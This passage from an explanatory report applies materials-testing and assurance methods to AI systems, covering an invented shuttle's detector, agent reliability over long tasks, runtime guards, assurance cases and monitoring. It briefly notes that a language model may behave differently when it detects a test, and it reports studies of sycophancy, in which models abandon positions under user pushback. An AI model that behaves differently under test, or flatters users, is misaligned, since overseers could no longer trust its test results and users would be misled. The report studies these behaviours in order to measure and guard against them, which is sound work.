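Margins work for structures partly because engineers have studied the loads for decades, and standards give design values for loads such as the weight on an office floor. These loads also don't target a structure's weak points, and its strength follows known physics. Even so, Bakeer points out that the codes' partial factors do not directly suit structures that respond nonlinearly. If the stress grows with the square of the load, a factor of 1.5 on the load becomes 2.25 on the stress. The shuttle's braking distance similarly grows with the square of its speed, so driving at 6 metres per second instead of 5 lengthens it from 5 to 7.2 metres. Engineers can handle that case because they have the equation. They have no such equation for how a detector's range depends on a pedestrian's coat, and retraining can change that relationship abruptly.

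The experience behind the factors is even harder to reproduce. Taras counts about 70 years of experience with standard steel grades. Design codes are also replaced slowly. BSI's *Eurocode basis of structural and geotechnical design* says Britain will withdraw the first generation of Eurocodes only in March 2028, after a five-year overlap with the second. Developers replace learned components much faster, as Epic did with its sepsis model. A developer who applied concrete's factor of 1.5 to a learned component would lack the record of experience that justifies it for concrete.

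A comparable load exists where the surroundings place a measurable demand on the system and the system's capacity has the same unit. Both are distances for a driving system, wind speeds for a drone holding its position, and forces for a robot's gripper. A hospital could compare the hours of warning a sepsis model gives with the hours staff need to start treatment, although it would have to count patients without any alert separately. In all these cases, the margin helps engineers choose a design and notice trouble before a failure. The final acceptance of a learned component should still rest on counted encounters, because developers know least about the tail of its distribution.

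For a system that labels photographs or answers questions, the difficulty of an input and the ability of the model have no common unit. Testers can rank questions by how hard they are for people, but the model may answer a hard one and fail on an easy one. Users who try to make a chatbot misbehave also keep changing their requests until one works, so the load depends on where the system is weak. Testers could then predict little about next month's failures from the distribution of last month's requests, and would learn more by searching for the weak points themselves.

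## Specimen tests and strength values from materials science

Materials engineers cannot list every weak point either. Inspection cannot find all the tiny voids, broken fibres and badly bonded spots in a sheet of carbon fibre set in resin. So engineers cut samples from the material, break them, and use the spread of the results to set a strength that designers can rely on. The testers of the invented shuttle could assess its detector in much the same way.

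### Breaking specimens

A test standard fixes the shape of the specimen, the grips and the speed of loading, so two laboratories testing the same material should get similar results. In a common test for composites, technicians clamp a flat strip in a machine, pull it until it breaks, and record its strength and stiffness. They repeat the test with cold, hot and damp strips. The measured strength includes the effect of whichever flaw broke the strip, so the technicians don't need to identify the flaw.

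About half of a material is weaker than its average strength, so aerospace designers use a lower figure called a basis value. With 95% confidence, at least 90% of the material is stronger than the B-basis value, and at least 99% is stronger than the A-basis value. Aircraft designers generally need the A-basis value where the failure of one part could make the structure fail, and may use the B-basis value where other parts would take over the load.

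The simplest basis value is the lowest strength measured in a large enough sample. Let x be the strength that exactly 90% of the material exceeds. The weakest of n specimens is stronger than x only if all n are, which has a probability of 0.9ⁿ. For n = 29 this is 4.7%, so we can be at least 95% confident that the weakest specimen is no stronger than x, and therefore that at least 90% of the material is stronger than that specimen.

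| Share of the material above the lowest result | Specimens needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

Civil engineers use a characteristic strength, which 95% of the material exceeds. For composites, the standards organisation ASTM asks for only 80% confidence in this value, which would take 32 specimens by the same method. ASTM chose these levels so that composites would get resistance factors similar to those of other civil engineering materials.

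Engineers can learn more from a small sample if they assume a distribution. For a normal distribution, the basis value is the mean minus k standard deviations, where k depends on the sample size. A report by Britain's National Physical Laboratory lists separate factors for normal distributions, Weibull distributions (which engineers often use for brittle materials), and small samples with no assumed distribution.

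### The shuttle's detector at dusk

Suppose the testers of the hypothetical shuttle send a dummy across its path at dusk 29 times and measure how far away the detector finds it. The mean distance is 14.2 metres, the standard deviation is 2.4 and the shortest distance is 9.6. At full speed the shuttle needs 9 metres to stop with the required clearance. A developer who used the mean would claim a margin of 5.2 metres, but the B-basis value of 9.6 metres leaves only 0.6.

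Assuming a normal distribution, k is about 1.79 for the B-basis value and 3.08 for the A-basis value. The B-basis value is 9.9 metres, close to the shortest measurement. The A-basis value is 6.8 metres, so a planner designed to that value would have to limit the speed at dusk to about 4.1 metres per second. Without the normality assumption, an A-basis value would take 299 runs.

Even an A-basis value allows 1 encounter in 100 to fall below it. For the university's limit, the lowest-result method needs 29,956 runs, the same number as the test without failures. The basis value is therefore most useful during design, when it gives the planner's engineers a defensible distance after 29 runs, long before there are enough runs to count close passes.

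### Batches and requalification

Most flaws come from production, so they vary with the fibre, the resin and the oven cycle. If all 29 specimens come from one good batch, engineers can infer little about the next batch from their lowest strength. *Comparative experimental investigation of design allowable of composite materials* (2024) therefore tested specimens from two suppliers for bending, tensile and shear strength, and compared the groups with the k-sample Anderson–Darling test. The test compares whole distributions, not just averages. If the groups differ by more than chance explains, engineers should not simply pool them.

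Software will calculate a basis value even if the batches weren't recorded. In the *cmstatr Tutorial*, a guide to a statistics package for composites, the program calculates the value without them and then reports that it skipped two checks, one for variation between batches and one for outliers within them.

For the shuttle, a batch could be an evening, a camera or a training run. Twenty-nine test runs on one clear evening are a single batch, and the testers would do better with two or three runs on each of ten evenings. Those runs would still share one camera and one trained detector, so the basis value would apply only to that camera and detector together.

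A strength value also depends on the process that produced the specimens. In a data report on a Toray composite, Chavez-Salas (2025) names the sites where the company made and tested the panels. When a manufacturer changes the oven cycle or moves production, engineers usually test a smaller set of new specimens and compare the results with the old ones. If the results don't match, the old basis values no longer apply.

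The shuttle's testers could requalify a retrained detector with eight new dusk runs and reject it if the mean range falls below 12.8 metres. A detector whose range had not changed would fail this test only 5% of the time. One whose mean range had dropped by 2.4 metres would still pass about 12% of the time.

This shortcut is riskier for a detector than for a composite. A changed oven cycle tends to affect all the strips in ways engineers have seen before, whereas retraining can alter the detector's output for any image. The eight runs would therefore have to cover every condition that matters, and requalification would soon take as long as the original test.

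### From specimens to the whole aircraft

A strip of material has no joints, holes or curved edges, so its strength alone does not show that a wing will hold. Builders of composite aircraft use a building-block approach, with thousands of tests on specimens, fewer on elements such as joints and stiffened panels, a handful on components such as a section of wing, and one or two on a full structure. For the invented shuttle, the levels could be:

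| Aircraft | Shuttle | What appears only at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Specimen | The model: the detector on single images | How range depends on light and clothing |
| Element | A subsystem: detector and planner on recorded sequences | Misses in a row, and a planner that discards intermittent detections |
| Component | The system: the whole shuttle in simulation and on a track | Delays, and the effect of the shuttle's motion on its camera |
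| Full structure | The shuttle in a field trial on the campus | Pedestrians who change their behaviour |

Engineers predict the result of each larger test from the smaller ones. At full speed the shuttle travels 8 metres before it stops, so from a detection distance of 9.6 metres they predict that it will stay at least 1.6 metres from the dummy in 90% of dusk runs. If it comes closer than 1 metre in 12 of 29 track runs, something must be happening that the smaller tests did not include. For example, hard braking may tip the camera towards the ground, so that the detector loses the dummy and the planner releases the brakes.

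In 2009 Boeing postponed the first flight of its 787 after a test on a full-size airframe showed that the joint between the wing and the body needed reinforcement, even though the company had tested the material and many smaller parts for years.

The approach reduces the number of expensive tests because mechanics connects the levels. An engineer can use the strength of a strip in an equation for a panel, and the shuttle's testers can use a detection distance in an equation for stopping. For an AI model that answers customers' letters, no known equation predicts customer satisfaction from a benchmark score. Developers of such systems can still use the levels to locate a fault, but they need many more tests at the top level than an aircraft builder does.

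### Weak links and growing cracks

Large parts tend to be weaker than small specimens of the same brittle material, because they are more likely to contain a bad flaw. Weakest-link statistics treats a part as a chain that fails when any one link does. In Weibull's version, a part of volume V survives a stress σ with probability

$$P_{\text{survive}} = \exp\left[-\frac{V}{V_0}\left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_0}\right)^m\right]$$

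where V₀, σ₀ and m come from specimen tests. A part with 100 times the volume has a typical strength of 100^(−1/m) times that of the specimen. For m = 10 this is 63%, so a designer who used the specimen's strength directly would overestimate the part by more than half.

Repeated loads can break a part at a stress it would easily survive once. Engineers call this fatigue, and they measure it by loading specimens over and over at different stress levels and plotting the number of cycles to failure. On many such curves, the number of cycles N is proportional to S^(−m), where S is the stress range. With m = 3, a typical value for welded steel, a joint that lasts 2 million cycles at a stress range of 80 megapascals lasts only 250,000 at 160.

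Once a crack exists, engineers can estimate how fast it grows. A common formula is

$$\frac{da}{dN} = C\,(\Delta K)^m, \qquad \Delta K = Y\,\Delta\sigma\sqrt{\pi a}$$

Here, a is the crack's length, Δσ is the stress range, Y depends on the part's shape, and C and m come from tests. Growth speeds up as the crack gets longer. If a crack takes 12,000 flights to grow from the shortest length inspectors can find to the length at which the part breaks, an inspection every 4,000 flights gives them three chances to find it. If each inspection finds the crack with 90% probability, independently of the others, all three miss it in 1 case in 1,000.

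A trained model with fixed parameters does not wear out, so fatigue curves are of little use for the shuttle's detector, although the shuttle's camera and brakes do age. The mathematics of chains and cracks applies better to AI agents, programs in which a language model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps.

### Long tasks as chains

If an agent completes each step correctly with probability 0.99, and one mistake ruins the task, it finishes 100 independent steps with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. To finish 100 steps with 99% probability it would need a success rate of 99.99% per step. The same arithmetic rewards small improvements. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the number of steps H that a model completes with probability s as

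$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For a 50% chance of success, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases H from 69 steps to 693.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied this idea to METR's tests of agents on software tasks. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and an agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If the agent fails at a constant rate per minute of human time, this horizon is a half-life, and doubling a task's length squares the probability of success. The 80% horizon should then be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Across models, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported 80% horizons four to six times shorter than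 50% horizons, whereas a constant failure rate would make them about three times shorter.

In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord withdrew the constant failure rate and accepted another researcher's analysis, which had fitted Weibull curves to the same data. A Weibull curve's shape parameter is 1 if the failure rate is constant and below 1 if it falls over time. The fitted value was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, which seemed to mean that an agent that gets through the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the second.

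But a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve. Suppose an agent has a constant success rate of 99.9% per step in half of its tasks and 98% per step in the other half. It completes 90% of 10-step tasks. If every task had the same constant success rate per step, the agent would then complete 36% of 100-step tasks, but it completes 52% because most of its successes at that length are on easy tasks. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of the kind fitted to METR's data can never rule out a failure rate that rises within each task, however accurate the curves are.

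Repeated runs of the same task can show whether the failure rate changes as the task goes on. If the rate is constant, four runs of length t are as likely to all succeed as one run of length 4t, and this remains true after averaging over easy and hard tasks. The task length at which four runs all succeed half the time should then be a quarter of the length at which a single run does. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the four-run length was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4. In Zhao's model, this means that failures become more likely as a task goes on.

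Zhao's own estimates point the same way for all five leading models in METR's older data, and for three of the five with enough runs in the newer data. When the newer data are limited to tasks that people completed while being timed, the evidence disappears for every leading model. The method also assumes that longer tasks have the same mix of easy and hard ones as shorter tasks, and that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that goes on for longer. If a two-hour task is more than twice as hard for an agent, the result would look the same even if the failure rate were constant. The horizon data therefore don't settle whether the failure rate rises or falls.

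Data on AI time horizons are evidence against treating task outcomes as independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, six runs of a task would all end the same way only 3% of the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) calls the assumption of independent outcomes "certainly wrong" for these data.

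If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, rerunning failed tasks would raise the completion rate to 88% after three attempts, but with METR's pattern, no number of attempts would raise it much beyond two-thirds. A company that uses an agent should therefore run each of its own typical tasks several times and record which ones always fail.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Experiments that follow an agent step by step give better evidence about changes within a task. Sinha and colleagues had models look up numbers in a list and keep a running total, a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. Accuracy on each turn fell as the task went on. It fell further on later turns when the researchers put more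 errors in the history, and a history without errors restored much of the lost accuracy.

This resembles crack growth, because existing damage speeds up further damage. But the researchers found that models largely avoid the effect when they reason in writing before answering. In this mode, GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, which would mean about one failure in 3,000 steps if the failure rate were constant.

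Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models from 2025 or earlier and found that a constant failure rate per step gave the best fit in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But in the same data, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last. On a task that required following a chain of links, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time with 8 steps but 13% with 16, where a constant failure rate would give 76%. The paper's forecasts for longer tasks deserve no weight, because it projects 42% success over 8 steps from 61% reliability per step, which would give 2%.

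The kind of work can matter more than its length. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran 10 open models on tasks that would take a person from under 5 minutes to over 2 hours. In software engineering, average partial credit fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found differences even within one task. The model made more errors in recognising duplicate records as the task got longer, but it never lost count of them. With irrelevant text inserted before each step, the counting failed in every run.

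A single failure rate per step is therefore a rough planning figure at best. Regular inspection carries over better to AI agents. Suppose somebody checks the work of the agent with 99% success per step after every 10 steps and has it redo a faulty block once. If the checker finds every mistake, the chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 91%. If the checker finds 90% of them, the chance is 84%. Both figures assume the second attempt is independent of the first, which METR's results make doubtful, so a person or a different model might have to redo the block. The check should come before a mistake has spread too far to undo, just as inspectors have to find a crack before the part breaks.

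### User pushback as a load

In *Sycophancy as Material Failure under Pushback Loading*, Schessl (2026) applies materials testing to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Schessl treats a conversation as a specimen, the language model as the batch of material, the user's repeated objections as an increasing load, and a change of stance as failure. The data come from an existing benchmark with five user turns per conversation, and another model, GPT-4o, judged whether the stance had changed. The three "loading cases" are debates about opinions, questions that contain a false assumption, and questions that invite stereotypes.

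| | Debate | False assumption | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 10 | 17 | 17 |
| Conversations | 1,000 | 3,400 | 3,400 |
| Stance changed | 33.8% | 65.9% | 76.4% |
| Effect size, "velocity" | +0.34 | +0.15 | −0.04 |
| Effect size, "damage" | −0.31 | −0.17 | +0.03 |
| Variance due to model ÷ variance due to topic | 2.03 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

"Velocity" measures how fast the meaning of the conversation shifts from turn to turn. An effect size of +0.34 means that when a random debate that ended in a changed stance is compared with a random one that didn't, the first has the higher velocity about 67% of the time. The strongest of the 14 main measures had an effect size of 0.35. The effects for velocity and damage both reversed direction in the stereotype case, where the effects were very small.

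The materials vocabulary does not help much with these results. A model that abandons its position will usually produce text with a different meaning, so higher velocity is to be expected. The "damage" measures were lower in the debates that ended in failure, the opposite of what happens in a material. Schessl also compares the measures to Hooke's law, which predicts how far a material stretches under a new load, but shows only that the measures correlate with one another. Using 12 measures together did not detect changes of stance statistically significantly better than using velocity alone (AUC 0.60 against 0.58).

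A more serious problem is that results can change with the test setup. For one model, Qwen2.5-14B, the effect size for velocity in debates was +0.72 in the original data. When Schessl generated new conversations with the same parameters but slightly different wording, length limits and software, it was −0.02. If a steel strip's result depended that much on the testing machine, engineers would not call it a property of the steel. The failure labels can also depend on the judge. GPT-4o and a second judge agreed well on debates but poorly on false assumptions.

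Schessl acknowledges these problems, and some of the findings are useful without the analogy. In debates, the choice of model mattered about twice as much as the topic, though another calculation makes them roughly equal. In the other two cases, the topic clearly mattered more, so testers need many topics there. In the stereotype case, telling one model in advance to hold its position cut its failure rate from 63% to 3%.

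Results also differed between versions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its stance in 16% of debates and the later Sonnet 4.6 in 88%, and Schessl concludes that users must measure their own version. Batch requalification follows the same rule, so the comparison with materials is of practical use here. Otherwise, it has added little beyond vocabulary so far. It would be more useful if a model's "stiffness", measured in short conversations, could predict when the model will change its stance in longer ones.

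### Load without a unit

Such a prediction would need a unit of load. A testing machine applies a force in newtons, and 200 newtons is twice 100 for every specimen. Schessl counts the user's turns, but nobody knows whether the fourth "I disagree" is twice the load of the second, or whether it puts the same load on different models.

METR's use of human time to measure task difficulty is a more serious attempt at a unit, but the unit is uneven. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult 228 tasks were for 26 AI models and found that difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose steadily elsewhere. Difficulty for AI therefore increased much less from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases in human time. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities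 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

For a similar reason, the current tasks can't be used to measure time horizons at high reliability. METR gives no 99% horizon because estimating one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Ord points out that two curves that fit the existing data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

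Basis values don't need a unit of load if testers draw their specimens at random from real use. A company could pick 29 of last month's requests at random, give them to its AI assistant, and measure how many minutes an employee needs to correct each answer. It could then say with 95% confidence that at least 90% of such requests need no more correction time than the longest time measured, as long as next month's requests resemble last month's. The company must also assume that the assistant works the same way during the test as in real use. This may not hold, because a language model's behaviour, unlike a steel strip's, can depend on signs that it is being tested.

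## Guards, the assurance case and monitoring in service

Suppose tests show that the invented shuttle's detector misses the pedestrian in 1 of 100 encounters, and that more training data no longer helps. The shuttle may still meet the university's limit of 1 close pass in 10,000 encounters, because the limit applies to the whole shuttle and the developer can add parts that stop the shuttle when the detector fails. The main difficulty is showing that these parts work in the encounters where the detector misses the pedestrian.

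### A monitor that can brake

A runtime monitor, or guard, is a separate component that checks an AI component during operation and can trigger a safe response. The shuttle's guard might consist of a lidar, which measures the distance d to the nearest solid object ahead, and a short program that brakes whenever

$$d < 1 + 0.3\,v + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here v is the speed, a is the deceleration the path allows, and 0.3 seconds covers the delays of the lidar and the brakes. At 5 metres per second on a dry path, the guard brakes at 7.5 metres. The detector and planner need 9 metres, so the guard acts only when they are late.

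The guard works without identifying whether the object is a person, and an engineer can work out what it will do at every distance and speed. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call this approach runtime verification in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. Nobody can show beforehand that a learned component behaves well in all circumstances, so engineers check it in the circumstances that arise in service.

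A simple guard can also brake unnecessarily. On wet leaves it has to brake at 12.5 metres. If it used that distance on dry paths too, it would brake for people the planner was about to stop for anyway, and standing passengers could fall. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several guards, each suited to a narrow set of conditions (a "micro-ODD"), and a separate detector to choose between them. The shuttle could use a rain sensor as the detector, but it would miss leaves that are still wet after the rain has stopped.

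The guard also needs to perceive the surroundings independently of the detector. If it relied on the detector's list of pedestrians, it would miss everyone the detector missed. A system with several sensors can still fail if it combines their data badly. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed a woman who was walking with a bicycle. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that the car's sensors had registered her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the system kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that ignored such categories would have avoided that problem, though it would still have had to detect in time that she was moving into the car's path.

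Some guards don't need learned perception. For example, a conventional navigation system can keep an AI-controlled drone inside a permitted block of airspace. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own isolated track, which would make the campus safer but put a fence across it. On shared paths, a braking guard reduces only part of the danger, because braking doesn't stop a cyclist from hitting the shuttle from the side.

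### Two detectors and a shared cause

The developer could also add a second detector with its own camera. Suppose each detector misses 1 in 100 pedestrians. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same person in 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, encounters. Now suppose 10% of each detector's misses have a cause that affects both, such as low sun. If q is the miss rate and β the shared fraction, then

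$$P(\text{both miss}) = \beta q + \big[(1-\beta)\,q\big]^2 = 0.001 + 0.000081 \approx 0.0011$$

or about 1 in 900. The shared causes account for more than 90% of these joint misses. A third detector with the same weakness would improve the figure only to about 1 in 1,000. To reach 1 in 10,000 with two detectors, each would have to miss no more than about 1 in 1,000 people.

Shared causes of failure are easy to overlook because they often lie outside the detectors. Both detectors may run on the same battery, or both may have learned from images whose annotators skipped people behind hedges. Some situations are also hard for any detector. In San Francisco, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian under a Cruise robotaxi, which then dragged her several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included such a case.

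Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that there is no feasible way to validate that failures are independent, though they accept that tests can support modest confidence in independence. Their conclusion is right for strict targets. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 demands, no practical test can confirm that they fail together only once in 100 million. The shuttle's failure rates, however, are high enough to measure. In 10,000 encounters, the first detector would miss about 100 people. The second would miss about 1 of those 100 if the failures were independent, and about 11 with the shared causes.

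The lidar guard can catch many of the joint misses. The shuttle's specification allowed 5 detection failures in 100,000 encounters, so the guard would have to stop the shuttle in time for about 95% of the people both detectors miss. These are the hardest cases. Low sun affects a lidar much less than a camera, but a hedge hides people from both. If most of the joint misses happen at hedges, a guard that works 99% of the time on open paths could still fall below 95% on them.

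The second detector also makes the guard's hard braking tolerable because the guard intervenes less often. At 500 encounters a day, it would intervene about five times a day with one detector and about once every two days with two. Similarly, nuclear power stations use a limitation system that acts before the plant reaches its safety limits, so the shutdown system, which provides the guarantee, rarely has to act.

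### Stopping safely

A guard needs a safe state to bring the system to. For a train, that usually means stopping. Stopping is usually safe for the shuttle too, but not where it would block the entrance to a fire station. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis obstructed emergency responders. A better fallback for the shuttle would be to slow to walking pace, pull over at the next clear spot and call an operator.

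The fallback also has to work when the shuttle reaches the edge of its operating domain. If ice cuts the deceleration to 0.5 metres per second squared, the shuttle needs 25 metres to brake from full speed, so it is too late to respond once ice is detected under the wheels. The shuttle has to stop operating while the path is still dry, which is why a limit of 3 °C is safer than a limit of 0 °C. Fog and low sun can arrive within seconds, so the shuttle must drive slowly enough to stop within the stretch of path it last saw clearly.

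Someone outside the vehicle may know about a danger first. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* describes rules that let emergency officials send an electronic request for a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. The campus security office could be allowed to send the shuttle the same kind of request.

### Safe use of AI

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer guards because they believe testing alone cannot justify confidence in a critical system. If engineers know only that a system has run for n hours without failure, its chance of running another n hours without failure is about even.

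If engineers have examined the design and are already 95% confident that it contains no faults, however, the same n hours without failure make another 10n likely. They can then release the system in stages. A test of 10,000 hours supports the first 100,000 hours of service, and if those pass without failure, they support the next stage. Phil Koopman objects that early users bear more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but consider this acceptable if the risk is tolerable at every stage.

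Engineers get that prior confidence from understanding how a system works. They can understand the guard's short program, but nobody understands a learned detector well enough. A later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), therefore treats AI components as untrusted black boxes that need external checks. Bloomfield and Rushby want effort to go into "safe use of AI" rather than into "safe AI", which means trying to make the model itself trustworthy.

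This argument is largely convincing for the shuttle. But the detector's quality still matters, because a detector that missed 1 in 10 people would make the guard brake hard fifty times a day. If failures are independent, halving the detector's miss rate also reduces the joint failure rate as much as halving the guard's failure rate. The developer should improve whichever component is cheaper to improve.

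Bloomfield and Rushby concede a more serious difficulty, which is that many outputs can be checked only with more AI. Even a car's guard must rely on either a crude picture of the road or one produced by another learned model. They expect checks on systems built around a language model to involve more AI in most cases.

Conventional software can check some outputs no matter how the model produced them. If a language model plans the shuttles' timetable, a short program can confirm that no two shuttles use the same narrow path at once. But no such program can tell whether a model's summary of pedestrians' complaints leaves out something important. A second model might notice the omission, but it may have learned from much the same text, so the developer would have to measure how often both models fail together. Bloomfield and Rushby call for checkers that are different from the systems they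 monitor and demonstrably more reliable. Such checkers are hard to build where judging an answer is about as difficult as writing it.

### Building an assurance case

Somebody must now decide whether the university's hazard analyses, simulations, track tests and counted encounters are enough. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Its top claim states what the system achieves. The argument explains why smaller claims together establish the top claim, and evidence supports the smallest claims. A good case also records doubts, which *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls defeaters.

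The top claim for the invented shuttle might be: "On the mapped campus paths and in the stated conditions, release 12 of the shuttle comes within 1 metre of a crossing pedestrian in at most 1 of 10,000 encounters." A short case could look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The rule counts the right events | Hazard analysis, formulas from two separate teams, pedestrians' judgments of animated runs | Did any wheelchair users take part? |
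| Close passes stay below the limit | 29,956 encounters without one | Were enough of them at dusk? |
| The measurements are correct | Fixed cameras, checked in 40 runs with a tracked dummy | Could a hedge hide a close pass from the cameras? |
| No known situation makes the shuttle fail regularly | A simulator search that found 9 of 10 planted faults | Why did it miss the tenth? |
| The shuttle stops before leaving its operating domain | Track tests near each boundary | Does sun on the roof warm the thermometer? |
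| The tested release is the one in service | Matching software fingerprints from the test log and every shuttle | Has anyone replaced a camera since? |

The team has to answer each doubt or openly accept it as a remaining risk. They could answer the doubt about dusk by showing that about 1,500 of the encounters, or 5%, took place at dusk, the same share as in normal use. Answering the doubt about the cameras might require another camera on the far side of the hedge.

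Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's stricter version of the method, permits only five kinds of step in an argument: making a claim more precise, replacing it with another claim that implies it, splitting it into parts, calculating, and attaching evidence. The smaller claims must together guarantee the larger one. Those in the table do not, because an operator sometimes steers the shuttle remotely around a blocked path and none of the 29,956 encounters happened in that mode. The team has to test remote steering or exclude it from the top claim.

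Assurance 2.0 also separates what the testers measured from what they want to conclude. The testers recorded 29,956 encounters without a close pass, and they conclude with 95% confidence that the rate of close passes is at most 1 in 10,000. This inference assumes that the encounters were representative and independent and that the shuttle has not changed. Writing the inference down gives a reviewer something specific to challenge.

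The assurance case is finished when nobody can think of new information that would change its conclusion. This standard is demanding, but the result depends on who applies it. Before the collapse of Ronan Point, engineers could have applied it in good faith and still approved an unsafe tower block.

UL 4600, a US standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, also calls for an assurance case. It lists topics that the developer must address but doesn't prescribe a design or a pass mark for road tests. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, it has extensive requirements for indicators that show during operation whether the case's claims still hold. A developer could follow the standard closely and still choose a limit on close passes that the university would reject.

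### How a case fails

Bloomfield and Rushby name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards. People who write an assurance case usually want the system to pass, and they can easily collect evidence that fits their claim but would also fit its opposite. Suppose the developer demonstrates 100 encounters without a close pass. A very good shuttle, with one close pass per 100,000 encounters, would manage this 99.9% of the time, and a bad one, with ten times the permitted rate, would manage it 90% of the time, so the demonstration hardly distinguishes the two. In 29,956 encounters, the good shuttle would have no close pass 74% of the time and the bad one practically never.

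To counter this bias, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend writing counter-cases, which argue for the opposite claim. The university could pay a separate team to argue that the shuttle is unsafe. If the team tries hard and finds only weak arguments, that is better evidence of safety than another favourable report from the developer.

An assurance case can also rest on evidence about a different version of the system. Suppose the 29,956 encounters took 60 days, and an automatic update replaced the detector after day 40. The first 20,000 encounters concern a detector no longer in service. The remaining 9,956 support a limit of only about 1 in 3,300, even though the total in the report is correct. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that trusting any system requires, at a minimum, knowing what the system is and what the evidence relates to.

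Finally, the requirement itself may be wrong. By their account, no modern aircraft has had an accident because its software failed to meet its safety requirements. They attribute the failures to the requirements, as in the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. Similarly, even a perfectly built guard would brake at the wrong times if it enforced the shuttle's first, faulty distance rule. The table's first row therefore deserves at least as much attention as the long test in the second.

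### Monitoring after release

An approved shuttle can become unsafe later, and the problem should be found before anyone gets hurt. Safety performance indicators measure whether a claim in the assurance case still holds, and some of them, called leading indicators, can give this early warning. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a car that should stay at least one metre from pedestrians. If one car often comes closer, its sensors may be dirty, but if the whole fleet does, the design or its assurance case probably has a fault.

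The shuttle's close passes are so rare that the university needs a still earlier warning. A shuttle exactly at the limit would have one every 20 days on average, or three in 60 days, but it would still have six or more in 60 days about 8% of the time. Disagreements between the two detectors are much more frequent, at about 45 in a five-day week with the rates assumed above. A week with 70 would be very unlikely by chance, so the engineers could start looking for the cause within days. They should count the guard's interventions separately, because people whom both detectors miss don't produce a disagreement.

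Drift is a gradual distribution shift, such as a rising share of dusk encounters as winter approaches. The university can detect it before any close pass happens by comparing the current mix of light, weather and pedestrians with the mix in the test.

Indicators cover only what someone thought to measure, but incident reports can reveal other problems, such as a shuttle that is too quiet for a blind student. Airlines report all incidents and accidents, and the US Federal Aviation Administration can order repairs or ground a fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults improves safety in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect and the fleet keeps flying. This supports repairing known faults, but the model's assumptions need to be checked for a learned component.

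### Which changes void the evidence

After a change, the team should go through the assurance case and ask which claims depended on the old state. For the invented shuttle, the answers might be:

| Change | Evidence that no longer applies | Evidence that may still apply |
|---|---|---|
| The developer retrains the detector, with the same data or new data | Detection distances and counted encounters | Hazard analysis, brake tests, tests of the guard alone |
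| A technician fits a different camera | Detection distances and counted encounters | Brake tests, tests of the guard alone |
| The developer corrects one path on the map | Encounters on that path | All others, if the correction affects nothing else |
| The university adds a path beside a school | The mix of encounters, parts of the hazard analysis | Track tests under the same conditions |
| Many students start riding electric scooters | The mix of encounters, walking speeds in the simulator | Tests with people on foot |

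A separate guard lets the developer retrain the detector without repeating the guard's own tests. The developer still needs to re-estimate how often both fail together, because the new detector may miss different people.

Regulators also tie approval to particular changes. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) allowed Waymo to use a new vehicle and expand to areas including San Diego and Sacramento. In *Advice Letter 0004*, Waymo then asked the state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to approve an updated passenger safety plan. The CPUC approved the request with effect from 14 August 2026, almost nine months after the DMV's decision (CPUC, 2026).

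### Waymo leaves the freeways

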